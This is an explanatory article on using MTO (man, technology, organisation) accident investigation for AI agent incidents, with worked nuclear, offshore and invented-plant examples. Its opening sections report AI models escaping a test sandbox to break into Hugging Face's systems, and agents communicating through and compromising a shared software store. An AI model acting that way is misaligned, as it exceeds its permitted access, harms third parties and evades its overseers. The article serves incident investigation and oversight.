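# Investigating AI incidents through human, technical and organisational causes

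## What the approach is and why it is being considered for AI

MTO (man, technology, organisation) is a way of investigating accidents that gives equal attention to the people involved, the equipment they used and the organisation around them. Regulators and power companies in Sweden developed it for nuclear plants, and oil and gas companies in Norway also use it. Some writers now prefer HTO, with "human" in place of "man". Researchers have recently begun to propose similar investigations for AI agents, which are AI models that take actions through tools such as a browser, a terminal or an account. When an agent does harm, the cause may be the model, the person who set the task or the company that let it run.

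An AI incident often has more than one of these causes. In July 2026, during cybersecurity tests at OpenAI, several of its models escaped their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) described the models' actions as misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks. That is a fault in the models. But Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that there were signs of trouble weeks earlier, and that OpenAI's investigation found evidence that its training may have reinforced some of the behaviour. A lab that blamed only the model could stop using it and then train the next one in the same way.

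The reasoning behind this approach is older than AI. *Methods for accident investigation* (Sklet, 2002), a Norwegian survey of the field, starts from the premise that major accidents almost never have a single cause. One definition it quotes counts something as a cause if the accident would not have happened without it. Several things usually meet that definition. Suppose an agent deletes a customer's database because the model misread an instruction, the user had given it an administrator's password, and the company had turned off human approval for deletions. If any one of these had been absent, the database would not have been deleted. But fixing only the misreading would leave the agent with the password and no approval step, and sooner or later it will make some other mistake under the same conditions.

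The cause that gets named also depends on who is choosing. Sklet cites the sociologist Andrew Hopkins, who studied the inquiry into the explosion at the Longford gas plant in Australia. Hopkins found that the parties picked causes on three different principles: their own interest, what they could most easily control, and what would create legal liability. MTO partly guards against this because it requires investigators to look for human, technical and organisational causes before they settle on any. Giving the three equal attention does not commit investigators to finding that the operator, the machine and the management contributed equally.

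### From Three Mile Island to the Swedish method

Most of the older methods came from engineers and dealt with equipment. Analysts first used fault trees, for example, in 1961 to evaluate the launch control system of the Minuteman missile. According to Hollnagel and Speziali's *Study on Developments in Accident Investigation Methods* (2008), a survey for the Swedish nuclear regulator, two disasters broadened this focus. Investigators started to take human factors seriously after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, and organisational factors after Chernobyl in 1986. Hollnagel and Speziali think that investigation methods typically lag 20 years or more behind the systems they are meant for, because people revise a method only once it has plainly failed on a new kind of accident. If that holds for AI, labs will be investigating agents with methods designed for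 other systems for some time.

After Three Mile Island, Sweden's government ordered a national reactor safety investigation, which called for a view of safety that included human and organisational aspects and recommended four new posts for "man-machine" questions at the regulator, then called SKI. The idea met resistance. In *MTO*, a personal account of those years, Dahlgren Persson recalls being told on joining SKI in 1984 that human error was "not a problem in Swedish plants", which were highly automated and forgiving in design. The name MTO came from an SKI job advertisement for an expert on the interplay between man, technology and organisation, a field that no professional title covered. The industry adopted the acronym at once, largely because "man-machine" had a bad reputation.

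The working method came from the United States, where the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), an industry body, ran a trial programme at several utilities. INPO modelled the trial on the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which takes anonymous reports and does not punish the people who file them. The trial led to the Human Performance Evaluation System, or HPES (later sources have "Enhancement" for "Evaluation"). *Managing Human Performance* (Bishop and LaRhette, 1987) describes how workers reported their own errors and a specially trained coordinator at the plant looked for the conditions that had produced them and recommended changes. *The human performance evaluation system at Virginia Power*, a 1989 conference paper, reports that 34 American utilities and three foreign ones had joined voluntarily by then.

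Andersson and Rollenhagen write in *The MTO Concept and Organisational Learning at Forsmark NPP, Sweden* that Swedish nuclear plants adopted root-cause analysis in the mid-1980s, mostly using a technique derived from HPES. A root cause is one whose removal is supposed to prevent a recurrence, though safety researchers dispute whether a single one exists. SKI dates the industry's use of the MTO method itself to the 1990s. The dates probably differ because the earlier one refers to an American technique and the later one to the Swedish version that grew out of it.

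Andersson and Rollenhagen report that the early version let analysts stop too soon, at direct causes. One reason they suggest is that analysts may feel uneasy on finding that the root cause lies with management. Another is that culture and organisation are abstract things to write down as causes. HPES also did not require the analysis to extend to higher management, so whether it did depended on the analyst's judgement. The Forsmark plant changed its manual to push analysts further. The weakness matters for AI because labs largely investigate themselves, and an employee who traces an incident to a decision by senior staff is in much the same position as the analyst at Forsmark.

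The term MTO also caused confusion. Andersson and Rollenhagen distinguish MTO as a set of analytical techniques, as a specialism for people trained in psychology and human factors, and as a general habit of thinking about a plant as one system. Dahlgren Persson complains that the industry took it mainly as a technique for analysing events, and often as an analysis of the *person*, which is nearly the opposite of what she had wanted. But she gives one example of the wider idea taking hold. In 1995 the Oskarshamn plant reported to the regulator that one of its reactors had slipped below its assumed level of safety. The plant could not identify any single reportable failure, and a search for a broken part or a careless operator would have found neither. It attributed the decline mainly to organisational shortcomings that had built up over time.

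### Who uses it now

*Man-Technology-Organisation*, by the Swedish Radiation Safety Authority (SKI's successor), describes how the authority currently reviews nuclear plants from this perspective. Its inspectors interview staff at all levels and check whether the plants follow their own management systems, whether staffing and skills are adequate, and whether there is a good system for investigating events. MTO in this sense is ongoing oversight that includes accident inquiries. Rollenhagen (2000) noted that the concept had also begun to influence occupational and medical safety in Sweden.

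Norway's petroleum industry uses the human, technical and organisational (MTO) approach mainly to investigate incidents. Working Together for Safety, an industry body, advises investigators in its *Recommended practice for investigations and inquiries into HSE incidents* (2020; HSE stands for health, safety and environment) to analyse events, causes, barriers and remedies "from an MTO perspective". Its companion guidance, *Statistics and analysis of HSE incidents and data* (2025), describes MTO as widely used across the industry and recommends it where human, technical and organisational causes are intertwined. The guidance also lists three drawbacks: MTO does not suit accidents with purely technical or purely human causes, it has no clear rule for where an account of events should start and end, and its diagrams show parallel events badly. The last drawback could be serious for AI, where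 many agents may be running at once.

Hollnagel and Speziali sort methods by coupling (how quickly trouble in one part of a system spreads to others) and tractability (how fully anyone can describe the system before it changes). A nuclear plant as a whole is tightly coupled and hard to describe, so they recommend methods other than MTO for accidents that involve the entire plant. In its preface to their study, SKI found MTO suitable for the somewhat complex incidents that make up most of what the industry investigates, but too much work for simple ones. It is unclear where AI agents fall on these two scales, but they may well be both tightly coupled and hard to describe.

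Vatn and Myklebust (2026), in *Human factors in the age of AI*, apply the human, technology and organisation framework to workplaces that adopt AI, and add regulation as a fourth element. They focus on the design of work, so they offer no procedure for investigating incidents. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) proposes one, drawing on human-factors methods from aviation and similar fields. It starts with the training, development and design choices that predispose an agent to incidents. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) argues that insurers should press for thorough inquiries after agent failures, and that these should examine the company's deployment decisions, including whether human oversight was in place and working. Its model is aviation, where investigators routinely trace the organisational decisions behind a technical fault.

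### The basic terms

An accident is a sequence of events that injures people or damages property or the environment. A near miss is an event that could have done so but did not, because someone intervened in time or because of luck. Safety engineers have sometimes reserved "incident" for events of moderate severity. In AI the word is broader, and its definition is disputed. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, compared the definitions in use and found that the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, includes near harm, whereas the OECD's definition and the EU AI Act's "serious incident" require that harm has occurred.

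The broader sense is more useful for finding causes. Ziedelis and Noel (2012), in *Application and Selection of Nuclear Event Investigation Methods, Tools and Techniques*, concluded from a survey of European nuclear practice that near misses typically have the same root causes as major incidents and differ only in outcome, which they attributed to luck. An investigator can learn nearly as much from an agent that tried to delete a database but lacked the password as from one that succeeded.

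A barrier is anything technical, human or organisational that people rely on to stop a sequence of events from ending in harm. In an industrial plant, it may be a valve, a written procedure or a supervisor. For an AI agent, it may be a sandbox (a closed environment with no route to outside systems), a limit on permissions, or a person who must approve certain actions. A contributing factor is a condition or act that made the incident more likely or worse but was not enough to cause it alone. Removing it would not necessarily have prevented the incident, so the term is looser than "cause".

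In AI, a lab is a company that trains the most advanced models, and a deployer is an organisation that puts an AI system to use, whether or not it built the system. A transcript is the stored record of what an agent read, wrote and did during a run. It may include the chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. Investigators of industrial accidents seldom have such a detailed record of the actor closest to the event. But the chain of thought may not reflect everything that drives the action, and a transcript covers only the agent's side. Sidhu and colleagues point out that understanding an incident also requires organisational records, such as those of design changes after release, accepted risks, and how staff approve or escalate decisions.

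### Deployment inside the lab

"Deployment" usually suggests a product with customers, and Sidhu and colleagues discuss monitoring only for systems in production. That scope would leave out the best documented incidents of 2026. The model that did most to drive the Hugging Face intrusion was a research prototype that OpenAI (2026) said it had never intended to release publicly. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* also describes earlier incidents inside the company. In May, agents used a shared software store to communicate with one another, and in early July, agents compromised it badly enough to cause an outage. No outside customer had set any of these tasks, but the agents had tools and acted on real systems, including, in July, one that belonged to another company.

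An investigation into causes has to treat a lab's use of its own models in testing and research as deployment. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, partly covers such use. Its definition of a critical safety incident includes a model using deception to get around its developer's controls, if this materially increases catastrophic risk. That can happen before the model is released. The law makes an exception for evaluations designed to elicit the deception.

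Internal use also changes whom an inquiry must examine. With a released product, the lab, the deployer and the user may be three separate parties, each with some reason to blame the others. In an internal test, one company fills all three roles, so nobody outside it has a record to compare with its own, and much depends on which outsiders the company gives access to.

### Kinds of evidence

Manuals and surveys of methods show what investigators should do, and studies of investigators show how far they do it. Ziedelis and Noel found that European nuclear inquiries still tended to stop at technical causes, although MTO was among the four most used methods. A single inquiry can trace one event deep into an organisation but cannot show how common its causes are. Pooled reports can show patterns, but only among reported events, and often from thin accounts. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025),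 which draws on 962 cases from the AI Incident Database, is informative about how companies and the public responded, and found that having an identifiable responsible party did not necessarily bring more accountability. A lab investigating its own incident has the fullest access but also the strongest interest in the conclusion. Outside investigators can correct for that interest, but only within the limits the lab sets. In the Hugging Face inquiry by METR (2026), an independent evaluator of AI models, three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's premises and concentrated on model behaviour between 7 and 13 July. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI had chosen those dates. Such an inquiry is good evidence about the models but weaker evidence about the company's decisions in the preceding months. In replay experiments,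 researchers restart a model from a point in an incident's transcript, often with altered evidence, to test whether it would act the same way again. These experiments cannot explain why anyone gave the model the access it had.

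## How an MTO investigation is carried out

In an MTO investigation, the team uses one worksheet to chart the events and their causes, compare the events with normal practice, and list the barriers that failed or were missing. It then recommends changes. Sklet gives two basic questions for the analysis. The first is what could have stopped the sequence of events, which is mostly about the hours or days around the incident. The second is what the organisation could have done earlier to prevent it, which often leads back to decisions made years before.

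An invented example makes the steps easier to follow. A chemical plant has two pumps for its cooling water. Pump A runs all the time, and pump B stands by to start automatically if A stops. One Monday a technician replaces a worn seal on pump B and leaves its inlet valve closed. Early on Thursday pump A fails. Pump B starts but has no water to pump, and the operators have to shut down the plant. No one is injured.

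### Gathering the facts

The effort an investigation deserves depends partly on how serious the incident could have been. Working Together for Safety advises companies to grade an incident by the most serious outcome it could have had under slightly different circumstances. If the operators at the invented plant had reacted more slowly, a reactor might have overheated, so the plant manager orders a full investigation even though the plant has lost only a day's production. Tinmannsvik and Kjellén (2018), in *Granskning etter hendelser* ("Investigation after incidents"), a guide for the Norwegian construction industry, describe three levels of effort. A foreman and a safety representative look into every reported incident, a group of specialists investigates the more serious or frequent ones, and an independent team investigates the rare cases with very serious actual or potential consequences.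 They also advise leaving guilt out of the investigation, because this helps the team find a wider range of causes.

The team first collects evidence that may disappear. At the plant, they photograph the valve before anyone opens it and copy the alarm lists and control system logs before the system overwrites them. Working Together for Safety suggests the memory aid "4P": people, plant, places and procedures. The team should know who was where, what equipment those people were using and which procedures applied to the job.

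Working Together for Safety also tells investigators not to form hypotheses until the analysis. Hollnagel and Speziali doubt that anyone can start with a completely open mind, since every method directs attention to some things and away from others. The advice may still help keep investigators from settling on an explanation too early. Within an hour of the shutdown, everybody at the plant will know that the technician left the valve closed, and it will be tempting to treat that as the answer.

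The Norwegian guidance recommends that interviews follow a sequence called PEACE. The investigators plan their questions, explain the purpose of the investigation, let the person give an account without interruption, close on good terms, and afterwards evaluate together what they heard. At least two investigators should be present, and the person may bring a safety delegate or a union representative. Questions should be open. "What did you do after you fitted the seal?" will get a better answer than "Did you forget to open the valve?", which already contains the investigator's theory. Holding the interviews soon after the incident also helps, because people forget quickly and their memories change as they talk to one another. Investigators should never draw conclusions from witness statements alone, so if the technician says that someone called him away to a leak, the team checks the call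 log.

### The event and cause diagram

The team then works backwards from the incident to put the events in order, often using sticky notes on a long sheet of brown paper. In the finished diagram, the events run from left to right, and the causes of each event branch off at right angles. The diagram for the invented plant would contain the following.

| Time | Event | Causes |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 09:00 | The technician closes pump B's inlet valve so that he can work on the seal | None to look for: the job should start this way |
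| Monday 13:30 | He fits the new seal and leaves with the valve still closed | Human: an urgent call to a leak interrupts him. Technical: the valve looks the same open or closed. Organisational: the job sheet ends at "seal fitted" |
| Monday 14:45 | The supervisor signs off the job at her desk | Human: she trusts an experienced technician. Organisational: she has 14 jobs to sign off before the shift ends |
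| Monday 15:00 | The control room puts pump B back on standby | Technical: a panel light shows that the pump has power, but not whether water can reach it. Organisational: nobody has to test a pump after a repair |
| Thursday 02:10 | Pump A stops | Technical: a worn bearing seizes |
| Thursday 02:11 | Pump B starts, gets no water and cuts out; the operators shut down the plant by 02:19 | Technical: the inlet valve is closed |

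Investigators don't need to explain every event. Sklet describes a test for significant events from the US Department of Energy's version of this kind of chart. The investigator first asks whether the accident would have happened without the event. If so, the event is not significant. Otherwise, the investigator asks whether it was a normal activity that had its intended result. The incident could not have happened if the technician had never closed the valve, but closing it was correct and did what he wanted, so the team looks instead at why he left it closed.

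Sources differ on when to consider organisational causes. Sklet's description places technical and human causes under the events and introduces organisational causes with the barriers. Working Together for Safety calls for considering all three at every stage, both separately and in how they affect one another. The second approach seems safer, because a team that leaves organisational causes until last may run out of time for them.

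Even this small case shows that parallel events are hard to represent in the diagram. The bearing in pump A had been wearing out for weeks, before and during the repair of pump B. A single line of events has no good place for that wear, so the diagram makes the failure on Thursday morning look as if nothing led up to it.

### Change analysis

Next, the team compares each event with the normal or earlier way of doing the same thing. Sklet reproduces a worksheet that sorts the differences by what happened, when, where, who took part and how managers controlled the work. The team describes the accident and the accident-free situation side by side, then judges what effect each difference had.

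The team's conclusions depend on which earlier situation it chooses for comparison. At the invented plant, a technician last replaced the seal on pump B eight months ago. As in the incident, he worked alone, the supervisor signed at her desk, and nobody tested the pump afterwards. But nobody called him away, and he remembered the valve. A team that compared only these two jobs would conclude that the interruption was the only cause.

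Three years ago, a second technician checked the valves, and the crew ran the pump for ten minutes before handing it back. Management dropped the test run two years ago to shorten maintenance, and the second check ended a year later when management cut the maintenance crew. Whoever dropped the test could justify it by the second check, which was still in place, but those who later cut the crew may not have known that the test was gone. Sklet warns that change analysis can miss the combined effect of changes made at different times, and suggests comparing the accident with more than one earlier situation.

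The team also compares what happened with the written procedure. The procedure requires the supervisor to inspect the pump before she signs, but supervisors at the plant stopped doing this long ago, so she followed common practice when she signed without inspecting it. Working Together for Safety lists the diagram's ability to show such gaps as an advantage of MTO. If nobody follows a rule, the problem is probably the rule or the workload, and the team should examine those before it criticises the supervisor.

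### Barrier analysis

The team now lists the barriers that could have stopped the sequence and draws the failed and missing ones below the events. The worksheet in Sklet has four questions about each barrier: what it was, how it performed, why it failed, and how that affected the accident. Tinmannsvik and Kjellén add a scale for the barrier's status: irrelevant to the hazard, relevant but not in place, in place but not used, used but ineffective, or effective. This is more useful than a plain "failed" because a barrier that nobody used needs a different remedy from one that did not work.

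| Barrier at the invented plant | What happened | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Written step to reopen the valve | The job sheet did not include one | Not in place |
| Supervisor's inspection | She signed at her desk | In place but not used |
| Test run after repairs | Management had dropped it | Not in place |
| Panel light | It came on although the valve was closed | Used but ineffective |
| Low-flow cut-out on pump B | It stopped the pump before serious damage | Effective |
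| Manual shutdown | The operators finished it within eight minutes | Effective |

The report should also include the last two rows, which show the barriers that held. Working Together for Safety calls for reporting such barriers, and anyone looking for savings next year should know that the cut-out saved a pump.

Tinmannsvik and Kjellén point out that MTO's wide definition of a barrier can make it hard to separate barriers from other safety measures. For example, the step missing from the job sheet appears as a cause in the first table and as an absent barrier in the second. This double listing probably does little harm in a single investigation, but it would distort any count of causes and barriers across many investigations.

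By this stage the team can answer the two guiding questions. An inspection on Monday afternoon, a test run or a better panel light could have stopped the sequence. Earlier, management could have checked which safeguards would remain, both before it dropped the test and again before it cut the crew.

### Recommendations

Recommendations may be technical, human or organisational, and each should follow from a cause that the team has found. Working Together for Safety wants them to be specific, measurable, achievable, realistic and time-bound, and to last without depending on anyone's initiative. It also ranks measures that make an incident less likely above measures that limit the damage. For the invented plant, the team might make these three:

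- **Technical:** by the end of June, fit position sensors to the inlet valves of both pumps, so that the panel cannot show a pump as available while its valve is closed.
- **Human:** by the end of March, train all maintenance staff to hang a tag on any closed valve, and tell the control room, before they leave an unfinished job.
- **Organisational:** restore the test run at once, and require a written review of the remaining safeguards before management drops any test or cuts any crew that carries out safety checks.

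A team that stopped at "the technician forgot" would have finished in a few hours. It would probably have recommended a reminder to all staff and a refresher course, or perhaps a warning, for the technician. He might well never leave a valve closed again, but the job sheet would still end at "seal fitted", the panel light would still come on, and the next technician to take an urgent call would have only memory to rely on. The team would also not have learned that management had removed two safeguards in two years.

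"Forgot" may not even describe the human part accurately. *Accident investigation*, a page by Britain's Health and Safety Executive, separates slips from mistakes. An operator who reaches for one control and operates another has made a slip, and moving or redesigning the controls or adding a check may prevent it. If the operator believes the wrong control is the right one, that is a mistake and needs a quite different remedy. Suppose the technician thought the control room staff always reopened the valve themselves when they put a pump back on standby. Then he forgot nothing, so a reminder would be useless, and the plant would have to settle whose job it was to reopen the valve.

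Under the Norwegian guidance, the manager who ordered the investigation, not the team, decides which recommendations to carry out and records the reason for refusing any. The company should not close a recommendation just because it has been moved to another list, such as a plan for future modifications. The guidance also describes a trend towards teams that make no recommendations and leave the remedies to methods known as "learning teams" or "causal learning".

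### How far back to go

Tinmannsvik and Kjellén write that most teams start the timeline where the activity that led to the accident began. If the team finds an earlier cause, it adds that to the timeline. For the most serious accidents, the timeline may go back weeks or months, for instance to when a contract was awarded. At the invented plant, the timeline first starts on Monday at 09:00. The team extends it back two years once it learns about the test run.

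Deciding when to stop tracing causes is harder. Tinmannsvik and Kjellén say a good method should help investigators set "stop rules", but MTO has no clear rule of its own. Working Together for Safety says only that the team should go back far enough to include every relevant condition that clearly influenced the incident, so the team has to judge which influences are clear.

One rule of thumb is to ask "why?" four times. In Tinmannsvik and Kjellén's version, the answers should cover the event itself, the unsafe acts and conditions at work, the design of the workplace, and the management system. Here, pump B ran dry because its valve was closed. The valve was closed because the technician left in a hurry. Nobody noticed because neither the job sheet nor the panel covered the valve. These gaps came to matter because management had removed the other checks without asking what they were for.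 The number four is arbitrary, but having to answer four times makes it difficult to stop at the technician.

Sklet cites another rule, from the psychologist James Reason, that investigators should stop when they reach causes they cannot control. Different investigators should therefore stop at different points. A company should trace causes to failures in its own management and propose changes that it has the authority to make. A regulator should go further and ask whether weak rules or weak supervision contributed. But an investigation team from the maintenance department that applied the rule strictly would stop before it reached the managers who cut the crew, because it controls job sheets but not staffing. The rule works properly only when the person who ordered the investigation has authority over everything that might have gone wrong.

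In practice, analysts often stop for less principled reasons. *Accident Analysis and Barrier Function (AEB) Method* (Svenson, 2000), a manual for the Swedish nuclear regulator, lists four: the information runs out, the analyst accepts a familiar kind of fault as the explanation, the analyst finds a barrier that is easy to fix, or the search leads into a system the analyst does not know well. For example, an electrician may stop at a human error that a specialist in human behaviour would investigate further. "The technician forgot" fits at least two of these reasons, because it is a familiar explanation and looking further would take an engineer into a subject they do not know well.

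### The team and its judgement

To address the last problem, Svenson suggests pairing a human factors specialist with an expert on the technical system. An MTO team is usually somewhat larger. Tinmannsvik and Kjellén recommend three to five people and, for the most serious cases, a team with technical expertise, management experience in similar work, and knowledge of the regulations and of investigation methods. Working Together for Safety lists a leader whom all sides trust, a specialist in the method, experts in the relevant fields and a safety delegate who looks after the employees' interests. Where useful, it adds a human factors specialist, suppliers or a legal adviser.

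An independent team can be difficult to arrange. Tinmannsvik and Kjellén say that nobody on it should come from the unit where the accident happened, but accept that smaller companies may have to settle for only the leader coming from outside. In their example, a loader crushed a worker to death in a trench. One of the five investigators came from outside, and the other four worked for the client that had commissioned the construction. The contractor was invited to join but did not take part.

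Hollnagel and Speziali call MTO fairly easy to use but do not recommend it for novices. Sklet similarly judges that it requires specialist or expert training, even though he rates all three of its components (charting events, change analysis and barrier analysis) as suitable for beginners. The difficulty presumably lies in combining them, and in working out from details such as a closed valve and a signature what was wrong with how managers ran the plant. Working Together for Safety has a two-day course plan for investigators, but the course does not teach how to use particular methods. Participants should also gain practical experience on other investigations before they lead one.

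Experience matters partly because the method has no fixed list of causes. Hollnagel and Speziali write that investigators identify causes more from experience than from a well-defined set of categories. Checklists can aid the search. Sklet reports one by Jean-Pierre Bento with ten headings: organisation, work organisation, work practice, management of work, change procedures, deficiencies in the technology, communication, instructions, competence and work environment. Each heading has a more detailed list beneath it. "Work practice", for example, includes poor preparation and use of the wrong equipment. Working Together for Safety expects teams to look beyond any such list where necessary, and warns that it can be hard to get from a checklist to a real interpretation of the underlying causes. The headings also don't determine how to classify a finding. The supervisor's signature could go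 under work practice, management of work or work organisation, and two competent teams might well choose differently.

The team must therefore use its judgement to decide which earlier situation counts as normal, what counts as a barrier, how far back to go and which causes matter most. Tinmannsvik and Kjellén want the report to separate facts from assessments. The sequence of events, the deviations and the state of the barriers should rest on facts, while conclusions about underlying causes will depend more on the team's own view. The people under investigation should be able to comment on a draft. Working Together for Safety adds that the report should include conflicting witness statements and any disagreement within the team. These precautions allow readers to see where the team used its judgement, but another team might still have judged differently.

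### Three close relatives

STEP (Sequentially Timed Events Plotting), which Hendrick and Benner published in 1987, deals better with events that happen at the same time. The chart has a row for each actor, whether a person or a thing, and time runs across the top. Each block records one actor doing one thing, and arrows connect an action to what it helped to cause. The invented plant would have rows for the technician, the supervisor, the control room and each pump, so the chart could show pump A wearing while pump B was being repaired. The investigators check each row for missing actions and each column for the right order. They also ask whether an earlier action was enough to produce a later one. Pump A stopping was not enough to cut off the cooling, so they would look for another cause and find the valve. They mark safety problems on the chart and analyse them separately, and Hendrick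 and Benner advise letting others name "the cause". Sklet thinks STEP gives the best overview of events and rates it as suitable for novices. According to the Norwegian guidance, less visible matters, such as a plant's safety culture, are difficult to fit in.

AEB (Accident Evolution and Barrier function) is narrower, because Svenson charts only errors and the barriers that could have stopped them. Human errors go in one column and technical errors in the other, and each box has at most one arrow in and one arrow out. The technician's correct closing of the valve would not appear. According to Svenson, new analysts most often go wrong by including things that went right. Between every two errors, the analysts look for a barrier that could have broken the chain, and they assess what each improvement would cost and whether people would maintain it. In one of Svenson's examples, a 1983 accident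 at a Swedish hospital, a nurse unintentionally switched off the alarms on dialysis equipment and three of the 15 patients died. The chart marks 19 places for barriers, from better training to an independent alarm. Since removing any one error would have prevented the accident, Svenson considers it meaningless to name a root cause. Hollnagel and Speziali object that AEB can lead only to recommendations about strengthening barriers. That seems a little harsh, as Svenson also has analysts ask whether they could replace the vulnerable equipment or change the organisation around it. But those questions come after the chart, and a hurried team could skip them.

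HFACS (Human Factors Analysis and Classification System) comes from aviation and has a fixed set of headings, which MTO lacks. Hollnagel and Speziali describe its four levels. The first is unsafe acts, such as an operator's error. Behind these are preconditions, such as fatigue or poor communication, then unsafe supervision, such as pairing two inexperienced pilots for a difficult mission, and finally organisational influences, such as too little flying time because of budget cuts. At the invented plant, the closed valve would be an unsafe act, the interruption a precondition, the signature at the desk a failure of supervision, and the loss of the test run an organisational influence. Because the headings are the same in every case, an investigator has to consider the managers each time and can compare accidents more easily. But HFACS sorts only human and organisational causes, so the worn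 bearing in pump A would have no obvious place in it, and a team would still need another method to reconstruct what happened.

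## Single inquiries in nuclear power and offshore oil and gas

Real investigations are less tidy than the one at the invented plant. The company and the regulator both investigated each of the three events below, and they did not always trace the causes equally far back. They seldom used the name MTO, but together they covered people, equipment and organisation for every event.

### The loss of power at Forsmark 1

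At 13:20 on 25 July 2006, a short circuit in a switchyard sent a surge into the electrical systems of Forsmark 1, a reactor on Sweden's east coast. SKI and SSI's *Safety and Radiation Protection at Swedish Nuclear Power Plants 2006* (2007), an annual review by the country's nuclear and radiation protection regulators, describes the incident. The reactor shut down automatically, but its fuel still needed cooling and the plant had lost its outside power. All four emergency diesel generators started, but they needed electricity from battery-backed systems to supply their equipment. The surge had disabled two of the four battery-backed systems, so two diesels stopped, and the control room lost some of its readings. After 22 minutes the operators reconnected outside power by hand, and after about 45 minutes they had confirmed that the reactor was stable. The core had enough cooling throughout,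 and no radioactive material escaped.

People disagreed about how near the plant had come to an accident. The article *How close did Sweden come to disaster* quotes the plant's operating company, which denied any danger, and SKI, which warned that losing the other two supplies would have meant a total loss of power. Both statements can be true. Two supplies were enough that day, but a single surge had disabled two systems that were supposed to back each other up, which engineers call a common cause failure. Nobody could be sure that the others would survive a larger surge. According to the event report reproduced by the Laka Foundation, the common cause failure was the reason for rating the event at level 2 instead of level 1 on the seven-level international scale.

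The technical explanation came quickly. NS Energy reported that Vattenfall, the plant's owner, had traced the size of the surge to a protection system in the switchyard that did not work as specified. A design error had also kept the generator's breakers from opening when the frequency fell. Early reports, such as AFP's *Swedish Nuclear Shut Down Most Serious Ever* (2006), described two diesels that failed to start, but regulators later reported that they had started and could not connect. The difference matters for the remedy because there was nothing wrong with the engines. Nuclear Engineering International explained that the failed battery-backed units powered the instruments that measured the diesels' speed.

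On the human side, the operators had restored power with some of their displays blank, and SKI's preliminary view was that they had handled the situation correctly.

SKI had sent a team to the site for what it calls a RASK investigation, a quick inquiry meant to give the regulator its own picture of an event and of the company's response in the first day or two. In its review of the incident, SKI found that the company had not properly followed its own management system when making and testing technical changes. KSU's *The Forsmark incident 25th July 2006*, an analysis from the Swedish nuclear industry, likewise noted that the plant had replaced various electrical components in 2005 without testing them adequately afterwards.

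The electricity exchange Nord Pool (2006) reported the five conditions that SKI set for a restart. A purely technical inquiry could have produced the four that concerned equipment. The battery-backed network had to withstand surges better, the diesels and the control room displays needed secure power supplies, and the operators had to be able to control the plant's gas turbine from the control room. The fifth condition concerned the control room's instructions.

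SKI allowed the restart on 29 September, but placed the whole company under special supervision, with daily reporting and more inspections. On 11 October the operators had to shut down Forsmark 1 by hand because some relays had the wrong settings. A modification to the plant had introduced the fault, and the tests afterwards had missed it. In September, staff had also found wrong connections in a safety system at Forsmark 3, which the tests after rebuilding work had missed. Both faults were unrelated to the surge in July, and repairing the battery-backed supplies would not have prevented them, but all three events involved the same weakness in how the company tested its changes.

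The regulators' account of the July event does not use the term MTO, which appears elsewhere in their review as a heading for modernisation work. Forsmark had used the MTO method for about 20 years, and Andersson and Rollenhagen report that its senior managers had strongly supported the concept since 1988. Yet in January 2007, The Local's *Forsmark 'does not meet nuclear safety standards'* (2007) reported on an internal document in which Forsmark technicians described a long deterioration in the company's safety culture. Andersson and Rollenhagen had warned that competition and financial pressure could take away the time people need to think about the plant as a whole. SKI also had to withdraw its earlier, positive assessment of Forsmark's safety work. This misjudgement is also an organisational finding, but SKI was not the best body to investigate it.

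Other plants could use the technical lesson almost at once. Analysts found that Oskarshamn 1 had a similar electrical design, and its owner kept the reactor shut from early August until January 2007 while rebuilding the system. The event was still receiving attention abroad more than four years later, when the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Status of OECD/NEA Country Regulatory Responses to the Forsmark-1 Event* (2011) compiled regulators' responses.

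### The blowout on Snorre A

Snorre A is a floating platform in the North Sea, held in place by steel tethers. In November 2004 its operator, Statoil, decided to reuse part of a damaged well instead of drilling a new one from the top. Lindberg's *Blowout on Snorre A*, a history from the Norwegian Petroleum Museum, describes the well's earlier problems, including a stuck drill string and a hole in the casing (the steel pipe that lines a well). On 28 November, as the crew pulled tubing out of the well, the tubing acted like a piston and sucked in gas from the reservoir. The gas escaped through the damaged casing and came up through the seabed directly under the platform.

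By 19:42 the gas on board had reached 60 per cent of the concentration at which it could explode. Later that evening, people saw the sea "boiling" beneath them, and the crew shut down the main power to remove anything that could ignite the gas. But the standard way to stop such a blowout is to pump heavy drilling mud into the well, and the pumps needed the main power. At 22:45 the platform's managers decided to restart the generators. Helicopters evacuated most of the 216 people. The last 35 mixed mud from what they had on board, because supply ships could not approach through the gas. They had almost run out of mud when the pressure in the well fell to zero at 10:22 the next morning.

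Three inquiries followed within a year, and each went further into the organisation than the one before.

| Inquiry | Underlying causes |
|---|---|
| Statoil, January 2005 | Inadequate planning, poor appreciation of the risk, and failure to follow the company's governing documents |
| The Petroleum Safety Authority, the Norwegian regulator, 2005 | The same failures, plus too little involvement by managers and breaches of the requirements for well barriers |
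| Statoil with Studio Apertura, a university research unit, November 2005 | Slow integration of the Snorre organisation into Statoil, unclear responsibilities after reorganisation, too little welcome for objections, and weak expertise on risky operations |

Statoil's *Taking action after Snorre inquiry* (2005) announced the first set of findings and promised that staff would follow the rules in future. The trade press concluded that the cause was human error, a term the company had not used. The Oil & Gas Journal's headline was *Human error cited for Snorre A gas leak*.

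The regulator's findings make that headline hard to defend. Its investigators counted 28 nonconformities, meaning breaches of the regulations. Only seven occurred on the platform, while the other 21 occurred onshore during planning, the earliest more than a year before the blowout. The people who pulled the tubing were carrying out a plan that already had many flaws.

The investigators also found that there had been a warning one week before the blowout. On 21 November, gas and diesel flowed unexpectedly out of the same well, according to the summary of their report in *Deepwater Horizon-ulykken* (2011), a comparison of several offshore accidents by the Norwegian research institute SINTEF. Staff classified the incident as "red", a high level of severity. Onshore managers challenged the classification, and the company at first downgraded the incident, but Statoil's own investigators later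 recommended raising it again.

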